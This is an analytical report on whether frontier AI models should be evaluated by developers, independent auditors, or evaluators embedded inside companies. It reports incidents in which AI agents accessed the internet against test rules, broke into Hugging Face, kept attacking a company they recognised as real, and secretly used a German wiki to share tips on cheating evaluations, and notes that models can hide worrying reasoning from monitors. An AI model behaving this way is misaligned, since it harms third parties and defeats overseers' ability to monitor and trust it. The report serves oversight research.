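Insiders can also act on what they find. In July, Anthropic decided to check whether its models had ever reached the internet during hacking tests. It began reading records on a Thursday, halted all such tests the same day, and had found three incidents by Friday, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs. Few outside evaluators could get permission to read that much material in a day, let alone stop the tests.

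The last argument for evaluating in house is that whoever decides to release a model should be responsible for producing and understanding the evidence about its safety. A company that relies on somebody else's certificate may stop asking whether its model is safe. An outside firm supplied the test environment in Anthropic's three incidents, but Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

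This is a good argument as long as the company bears the consequences of its mistakes, and it bears only some of them. After July, OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But Hugging Face also had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to cause, and that burden did not fall on OpenAI. Responsibility will make a developer careful about its own losses, but it protects everyone else much less.

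### The role this position leaves for outsiders

According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, outside assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing methods, test the model with their own methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in classified subjects. The report recommends more outside testing as a model approaches a danger threshold. It also warns that few organisations can do this work well, because few people know both a dangerous field and how to draw out a model's abilities.

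OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of the first of these jobs. gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Before release, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could use fine-tuning to make the model highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. Its staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, making it as dangerous as they could, which took a great deal of computing power.

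OpenAI asked outsiders to review this experiment rather than repeat it. Over several weeks it sent them records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning method, and they recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of these in the final version and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI said it divided the work this way because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills for such experiments, so an independent attempt would probably not have shown the worst case.

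Testing gpt-oss in house seems like the right way to get information. If a small outside team had tried and failed to make the model dangerous, it might have failed only because it was small. The reviewers could judge whether OpenAI had designed a serious attack, but they had to take the company's word that it had tried as hard as it could. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the tests.

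gpt-oss is also an unusually favourable example. Once the weights were public, any well-funded group could fine-tune the model itself and embarrass OpenAI if the company had understated the danger. That gave OpenAI a reason to be honest which it wouldn't have with a closed model. Even so, nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so a later check of this kind could expose a mistake but not undo it.

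Repeating the developer's tests would be a stronger check than reviewing its methods. The Forum suggests it for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. But the assessor would need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts, and the Forum admits these are often hard to get. Some tests also depend on techniques or infrastructure that the company considers too sensitive to share.

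### What an evaluator can't unlearn

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. After a developer revokes an evaluator's access, the evaluator still knows what they learned on the job. Charnock and colleagues point out that this includes tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach a security problem, as well as facts. Evaluators who work on site also learn things by accident when they overhear conversations, see systems unrelated to the assessment, or talk informally with employees, who may say more than they would in a formal interview.

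Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer spent six months on a training method and then abandoned it. Two years later the evaluator takes a job at a rival, where a colleague proposes the same method. The evaluator could save the rival six months just by looking doubtful. A confidentiality agreement may forbid this, but the first company would never find out. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the duty of confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain secret. That exception is sensible, but it is no easier to enforce.

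The many clients that help to keep an evaluator independent make this worse, because its staff may then carry the secrets of several competitors.

Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be able to move directly to a competitor. Evaluators could agree to a waiting period before joining one. American law already imposes a similar one-year wait on certain senior bank examiners before they can take paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strict enough terms, an evaluator might in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee.

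A company accepts the risk that its engineers will leave with trade secrets because it needs engineers, and each outside evaluator adds to the risk of a leak. The trade-secret argument therefore has some force, mostly against showing outsiders how a company trains its models, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict tests of what a model does. Someone who spends a month attacking a model's safeguards learns a lot about those safeguards but very little about the training data. The Forum's rule that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" would be reasonable if somebody other than the developer decided what was necessary.

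Companies also worry about people getting hold of the model itself. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor allegedly used their access to get into Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, and then let colleagues use it. Every extra organisation with access creates another chance of unauthorised use, although one case isn't enough to tell whether contractors are a greater risk than employees.

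### The developer marks its own work

The obvious objection to in-house evaluation is that the same company builds the model, tests it, decides whether it passed and chooses what to tell the public. In 2026, several developers' models reached outside systems during testing, and these incidents gave some idea of how well those companies notice and report their own problems.

In OpenAI's case, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and it took another day to connect the alarm to the intrusion. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates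 that the current version of those systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

The earlier illustrative figures for in-house testing were based on managers learning of 90% of the serious faults their staff find. In this case, a warning existed inside the company for more than a month without reaching the people who needed it. In-house testing can fail even when testers find the problem and nobody wants to hide it.

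Anthropic's three incidents dated back to April, but neither the company nor its partner noticed any of them until the July review. One model kept attacking a company even after identifying it as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic reported this openly, along with other unflattering details. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own. Both judgements may be correct, but they are also the ones a developer would prefer, and Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

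Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google took longer to confirm that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, doing so only on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported it (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular, the outside testing firm involved, says it had told the affected developers in late July.

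Irregular's role complicates the objection, because it also set up the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases. NPR (2026) attributed the problem to human error. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and it blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Supporters of in-house testing can fairly count this as a disadvantage of contracting out, since a company that builds its own test environment has one less partner to coordinate with. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own infrastructure, during tests that its staff were running.

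A second OpenAI incident is more troubling, because the company apparently knew about it and said nothing. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that for about two months, the company's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

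OpenAI has a point about the missing standard. No American law required it to disclose the incident, though the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. But if developers have no duty to tell the public, they can withhold embarrassing results, and outsiders then gain little from even good internal testing.

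In-house testers also depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team within weeks of the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. A developer may have good reasons for reorganising its safety staff, but outsiders have no say in the decision.

### Whether outsiders would have noticed

Defenders of in-house testing can reply that outsiders with black-box access would probably have missed these incidents too. They are almost certainly right about the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so outsiders testing the next product would never have encountered it. Test conditions also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that running it with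 ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

A drop of that size can make a behaviour very hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 runs under the internal set-up and 1 of every 10,000 under the public one. An evaluator who makes 500 runs has a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour under the internal set-up but only about a 5% chance under the public one, so even a careful and honest evaluator could report that it never occurred.

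This shows that black-box access to a finished product is a poor way to find such problems, but not that employees must be the ones to look for them. A developer could give outsiders the internal set-up and the records of its test runs. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, got some of those records when they investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices.

Outsiders also did better elsewhere than the reply suggests. The UK's AISI ran its own hacking tests from 25 to 28 July. In 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to its incident report (quoted in Willison, 2026). AISI knew of no real-world harm. It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the tests ended (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that two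 outside partners had identified incidents in their tests of its models.

AISI had the advantage, though, of testing only days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, when any competent tester would have been checking for the same thing. It also had full records of its own runs. Anthropic's staff needed only a day once they started looking. Irregular, also an outsider, failed for months to notice that its own environment had an open connection to the internet. Whether testers worked for the developer seems to have mattered less than whether anyone had thought to check.

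The German wiki is harder for supporters of in-house evaluation to explain away, because it shows that outsiders can sometimes find out what a model has done by looking at the places where it acted. The outside researchers who investigated it, a group called the Nightingale collective, had no special access to OpenAI's models. They worked from the wiki's public record, where agents had made more than 15,000 edits and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, as Nolan describes.

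OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic read the disclosure, began its own review two days later, and on 27 July told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says it notified the affected developers before the end of the month. Anthropic's testers had all the access they needed from the start, but a competitor's embarrassing report prompted them to look for problems. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, as it did about the wiki, Anthropic might have kept running the same tests with the same open connection.

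## The case for independent outside evaluators

People who favour outside evaluation want the search for problems done by someone who has to look every time and doesn't work for the company that hopes for a good result, so that the search doesn't wait for a competitor's disclosure.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for outside auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They see two weaknesses in a developer's own testing. Close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, and they work under commercial pressure to approve a release on time. Outsiders could help with both. An auditor who works with several companies can also notice a fault they share and tell them how to fix it. However, Irregular served several developers and still missed the open internet connection in its own test environment.

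Brundage and colleagues think careful developers should want audits too. Customers can hardly tell a developer that spends heavily on safety from one that only says it does, and the second has lower costs. A trusted audit would let the careful developer prove the difference. But this incentive applies only to developers that need customers' trust, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, have not made selling their models a priority.

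### What the auditors would check

Under the plan, auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against the law, its own policies and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole to avoid what they call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor treats a true finding about one part of a company as true of all of it. For example, the auditor may have tested only the best-behaved of the company's models, or the company may have changed the filters around a model since the test. Safeguards that work in a single chat may fail when someone splits a harmful task across several innocent-looking chats. A company may also protect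 its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards.

OpenAI's July incident fits this description, because the model mainly responsible was not meant for release. A fully accurate audit of OpenAI's products could still have given the public a false idea of the risk.

Auditors would therefore need access to much more than the model. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, meeting notes, interviews with staff and records of the company's computing use, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. Auditors could study the most sensitive material on the company's premises. If the company refused a request without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. This would give them some leverage even where they have no legal powers.

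### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with a level so that readers know how far to trust it, because audits differ so much in depth. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
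| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training and testing records, freedom to remove safeguards, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
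| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet.

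The audits they recommend for now can catch carelessness but would probably miss a determined effort to hide something. A level 1 auditor, who relies mostly on the company's own statements, would probably have heard nothing about OpenAI's German wiki incident. A level 2 auditor would have asked for records of past incidents and interviewed staff in several departments. Since employees later told reporters that they had known about the incident for weeks, one of them might have told the auditor.

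### Auditors whom the developer neither picks nor pays

Higher levels of assurance raise the chance that an auditor finds a fault, but they do less to raise the chance that the auditor reports it, which is the other half of DeAngelo's formula. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on reporting. It compares audit schemes in fields from organic food to nursing homes, looking for lessons that could apply to AI.

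They warn that a "third-party audit" may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself if the company picks the auditor, pays it, decides what it may see and has to do little afterwards. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, for example, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. ORCAA reviewed the documents for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

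Raji and colleagues collect evidence from other industries that audits depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them instead of the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. None of this evidence concerns frontier AI, but evaluating a frontier model requires more judgement than measuring emissions does, so a tester's wish to please the client probably affects the results more.

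They conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay. Brundage and colleagues would still let developers pay for audits at the lower levels, with disclosure and limits on the auditor's dependence, and would require outside money only from level 3. But they called for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, the companies are instead hiring their own auditors by 31 December.

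Raji and colleagues also argue that internal audits tend to follow the concerns of customers and regulators. A company that sells software to the police will think more about what officers want than about the people they police. In AI evaluation, the neglected party might be a bystander such as Hugging Face.

They acknowledge that their survey was selective, and they suspect that some of these protections work only in combination. For example, good access may achieve little unless the auditor is also independent, as DeAngelo's formula would predict.

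### Non-profits and commercial auditors

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can try to cut the evaluator's income, hire a different one next time, or refuse access to the next model. The table shows which of these threats would remain under each arrangement if the law did not compel developers to cooperate. Its entries are inferences from how the arrangements work.

| Arrangement | Can the developer cut the evaluator's income? | Can it choose another evaluator? | Can it refuse access? |
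|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial auditor with a public inspector | Yes | Yes, among approved firms | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Non-profit that refuses developers' money | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled fund | Only by leaving the fund | No | Yes |
| Industry standards body | Only by leaving the body | No | Yes |
| Government tester | No | Sometimes | Yes |

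Every row has the same entry in the last column because money cannot buy a right of access. This weakness comes from being an outsider, and only a law or a binding contract can remove it.

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). No developer can therefore threaten its budget. But METR still needs a developer's permission to test its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy the developer.

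Evaluators that refuse developers' money have to find funding elsewhere. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job. Donors may also have strong opinions. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has many members who worry about AI. An evaluator whose backers expect danger may be too ready to find it. This is a reason to want a wider range of donors, and for evaluators to publish enough of their methods for a sceptic to check.

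Commercial auditors can grow as demand grows, but they usually depend on the companies they audit. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet. A firm whose only work was auditing the accord's six signatories, and which charged each the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

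Commercial auditors also have a stake in the rules on who may audit. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying who is qualified. The article recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, accreditation. It discloses that Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

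The accord does have a gap, regardless of who points it out. The proposed remedy deserves more suspicion, because each new qualification could remove some of Schellman's competitors. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence that occupational licensing improves quality and substantial evidence that it reduces the supply of services. They prefer accreditation through a professional organisation and would open accreditation to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists.

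Non-profits also have this kind of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, and more auditing would bring some of these organisations work or influence. Developers who recommend in-house testing have an interest too, so comparing motives can't settle the argument. But the auditors' interest does suggest that they should not write the rules for their own profession.

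### An inspector of auditors and a common fund

Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a non-profit body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To keep the body from being captured, they want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members.

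The inspector could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. This would be expensive, but it should discourage secret agreements not to look very hard, because the second auditor might find what the first ignored. Other safeguards do little to prevent such agreements.

Even with an inspector, developers could still choose and pay their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the auditors instead. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lowest contribution would pay for nine level 2 audits at $1 million apiece. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different company after a set period.

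In the earlier example, a developer could threaten $1.8 million of an evaluator's income. With a fund, it could no longer do this alone, because the evaluator's next job would come from the fund. It could still threaten to leave the fund, which would lose a fifth of its income if five companies contributed equally. That threat is weaker because every evaluator and every other company would notice, and a compulsory levy would remove it.

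Rotating evaluators also has a drawback. The evidence on rotation is mixed, according to Raji and colleagues, because an auditor who stays longer becomes more familiar with the client's people but also learns more about its business. Rotation could lose considerable knowledge at a frontier developer, where training methods and internal tools are private.

Insurers are another possible source of money. Brundage and colleagues like the idea because an insurer that pays for accidents wants to know the true risk. However, they report that some insurers have been moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and an insurer that won't cover a risk has little reason to pay anyone to measure it.

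### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a single standards body to test frontier models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests covering hacking, biology and deception, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Formal requirements could follow once the tests had proved effective.

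In July, Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The same week, a White House official complained to Curi that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

With only one tester, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one, but the whole industry might influence it together. The leading developers would fund the testing body and presumably have seats on its board, although Fortune (2026) notes that independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit there too. No single company could easily get a test changed to suit its own model, but the companies might all accept tests that they could all pass. The body would also develop the benchmarks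 used to decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need testing.

Government supervision is meant to prevent this. Fortune reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. A self-regulatory body for AI would therefore answer to a financial regulator unless Congress gave that authority to someone else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that such design choices will decide whether the body is effective.

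Testing in the month before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. A failed test also has to have consequences. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find, and a way to notify affected people outside the company. The need for consequences applies to every kind of outside evaluator, but most of all to a body that developers join by choice.

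Elon Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement in which rival American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill to do this and no reason to flatter each other, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate faults and to study what they were shown. Although OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's systems, competition makes a general scheme unlikely.

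### Government testers

A government tester doesn't need developers' money and can use classified information that private evaluators may never see. Brundage and colleagues credit British and American government testers with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, but still prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI.

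Freedom from commercial pressure doesn't guarantee a thorough test, either. The US standards institute NIST had nothing to gain from hiding flaws in facial recognition software, but according to Raji and colleagues, it tested the software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began to do so only after an outside project, Gender Shades, drew attention to the problem. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

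Governments also have interests of their own. The American testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's connection to the White House had recently become closer, as its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

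Critics fear that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

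These reports contain no evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Even if the centre gives the government excellent advice in private, people outside the government get no assurance from tests they never hear about.

An administration that wants its country's companies to lead the world has a reason to dislike unfavourable test results about them, while one in a dispute with a company might welcome them. This is a stronger objection to testers whose leaders and publications politicians can control than to public testing in general. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would limit that control. Britain's AISI published the results of its July tests within a week.

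### Too few people, and many who know each other

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, METR had between 21 and 50, and the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

A few hundred people may be enough for modest audits. If a level 2 audit took eight people six months and each of six developers had one a year (these figures are invented), the audits would take 24 person-years of work, a small part of what a few hundred people can do in a year. Brundage and colleagues also think the field could probably cover the lower levels widely, but not the highest ones immediately. The shortage is worse in specialised subjects such as biological weapons.

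The shortage of skilled people is an argument against every kind of outside evaluator, because non-profits, commercial firms and governments all recruit from the same small group. But the shortage isn't permanent, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills. Training can also make auditors more consistent. Raji and colleagues cite research in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review improved inspectors' consistency.

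Fear of lawsuits could further reduce the supply of auditors. A small audit firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems because it could be sued by the developer over an unfavorable report, or by someone the system harmed after a favorable one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

The field is small, and evaluators and developers often know each other. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Companies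 and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to the work.

Evaluators who refuse developers' money may still have friends or spouses at those companies, or hope to work there. Former employees may also own shares they can't quickly sell, because several of these companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. They would also require a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under somebody else's direction.

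Personal ties justify such rules, but they are a poor reason to prefer in-house testing, since a developer's own staff have closer ties to it than any outsider. Ties are also hard to separate from expertise. Someone who has just left Anthropic may be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues, but also knows things about the company's systems that another evaluator would need months to learn.

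## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator has a desk at the developer, a company laptop and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors, but works for a different organization. In transaction cost economics, this is a hybrid between producing a service in house and buying it. Coase observed that buyers of a service often put off deciding the details. An embedding agreement also leaves details open, but it lets the evaluator, rather than the buyer, decide what to examine next, within agreed limits.

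To do well on DeAngelo's formula, an embedded evaluator has to find nearly as many faults as the developer's own staff would and be as willing to report them as someone who has never been inside. Supporters have a good case that access helps evaluators find faults, but it is more doubtful that embedded evaluators would be as willing to report them.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can best check a developer's internal safeguards by testing the live systems. To learn whether a monitoring system works, for example, an evaluator has to send activity through the live system and see what it catches. A developer could build a copy for remote testers, but the real system changes constantly, and outsiders would struggle to check that the copy still matched it.

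Evaluators who work on site can also follow up on surprising findings more easily. They can ask an engineer what an odd record means, compare the answer with the written policy, and run a test to see which is right. Staff often know about gaps that nobody has written down.

Embedded evaluators could also study a model during training. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, whose written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 2% of the time at the start of one phase of training and over 20% later. A model may also stop writing down a worrying line of thought without behaving any better, so an evaluator who sees only the final version could miss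 the problem. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Having evaluators work on site can protect secrets better than giving them remote access. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who broke into the evaluator's network might use them to steal the model's weights or remove its safeguards. An on-site evaluator can work on a machine that the developer controls.

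### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the other companies.

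Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. Each company would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too, and testing finished products can't provide it, because a company can speed up its research without releasing anything. Developers may therefore have a selfish reason to accept embedded evaluators, since that is how they would get their rivals to accept them too.

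Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started placing outside evaluators inside the company, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

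OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised about two months earlier. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

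A law would leave companies less room to do that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of future AI legislation.

### Two short visits

Before these pledges, evaluators had worked inside a frontier developer only twice. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic examining only part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The visit was a one-off, and METR's public account does not mention any test of what happens after the monitors raise an alarm. Still, the evaluator found weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had not, and the company fixed one within a day.

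METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI in July and August to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only outside investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions that both sides had agreed beforehand. They could read what the main model's agents had done, but they could not query the model, so they could not change the conditions and see whether it did the same thing again.

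They also had far too much to read. Charnock and colleagues report that the evidence came to roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. If the three had split the message board between them and read for six eight-hour days, each would have had to read more than two entries a second. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the researchers could not directly examine OpenAI's infrastructure data to fill the gaps.

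OpenAI cooperated beyond the original plan. The visit was meant to last two days, but the company agreed to more time when the researchers had further questions. It also supplied a fuller set of transcripts when they asked. However, it kept the right to redact any non-public information from the report, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

Both visits count as embedded assessments, but the researchers at OpenAI had far less access than an employee would. They read a limited set of records in OpenAI's offices. Working on site is useful mainly because it makes it easier for the company to grant deeper access, though the company can still refuse.

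### What the agreement has to settle

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make, and recommend an answer to each.

The first is scope. They want evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models throughout training and use. As far as they know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the restrictions. Alignment would be the hardest to assess, because evaluators would need to be about as skilled as the company's senior researchers and would see some of its most valuable methods.

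They recommend giving evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work. The company should grant requests for more unless it can give a specific reason not to. The developer would then have to justify refusing access, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's rule of giving assessors only the minimum necessary makes the evaluator justify asking for it. Access to staff may also lead employees to censor themselves or move awkward conversations out of the evaluator's sight, which no contract can prevent.

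Charnock and colleagues want evaluators present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews that last as long as the questions require. A fixed visit is easier to budget for, but it may end before the evaluator has followed up the most important finding, and the developer may change its systems the week after. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it can choose a moment when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would make it harder to prepare a flattering picture, but the developer would have to arrange vetting and equipment in advance.

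The developer and the evaluator should agree on terms before work starts. The terms should cover access, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator, such as a promise not to sue over honest testing within the agreed limits.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would say whether the missing material affected the conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could stop publication as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part. But the public would learn the least about the worst findings, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need guarantees that developers can't block their findings.

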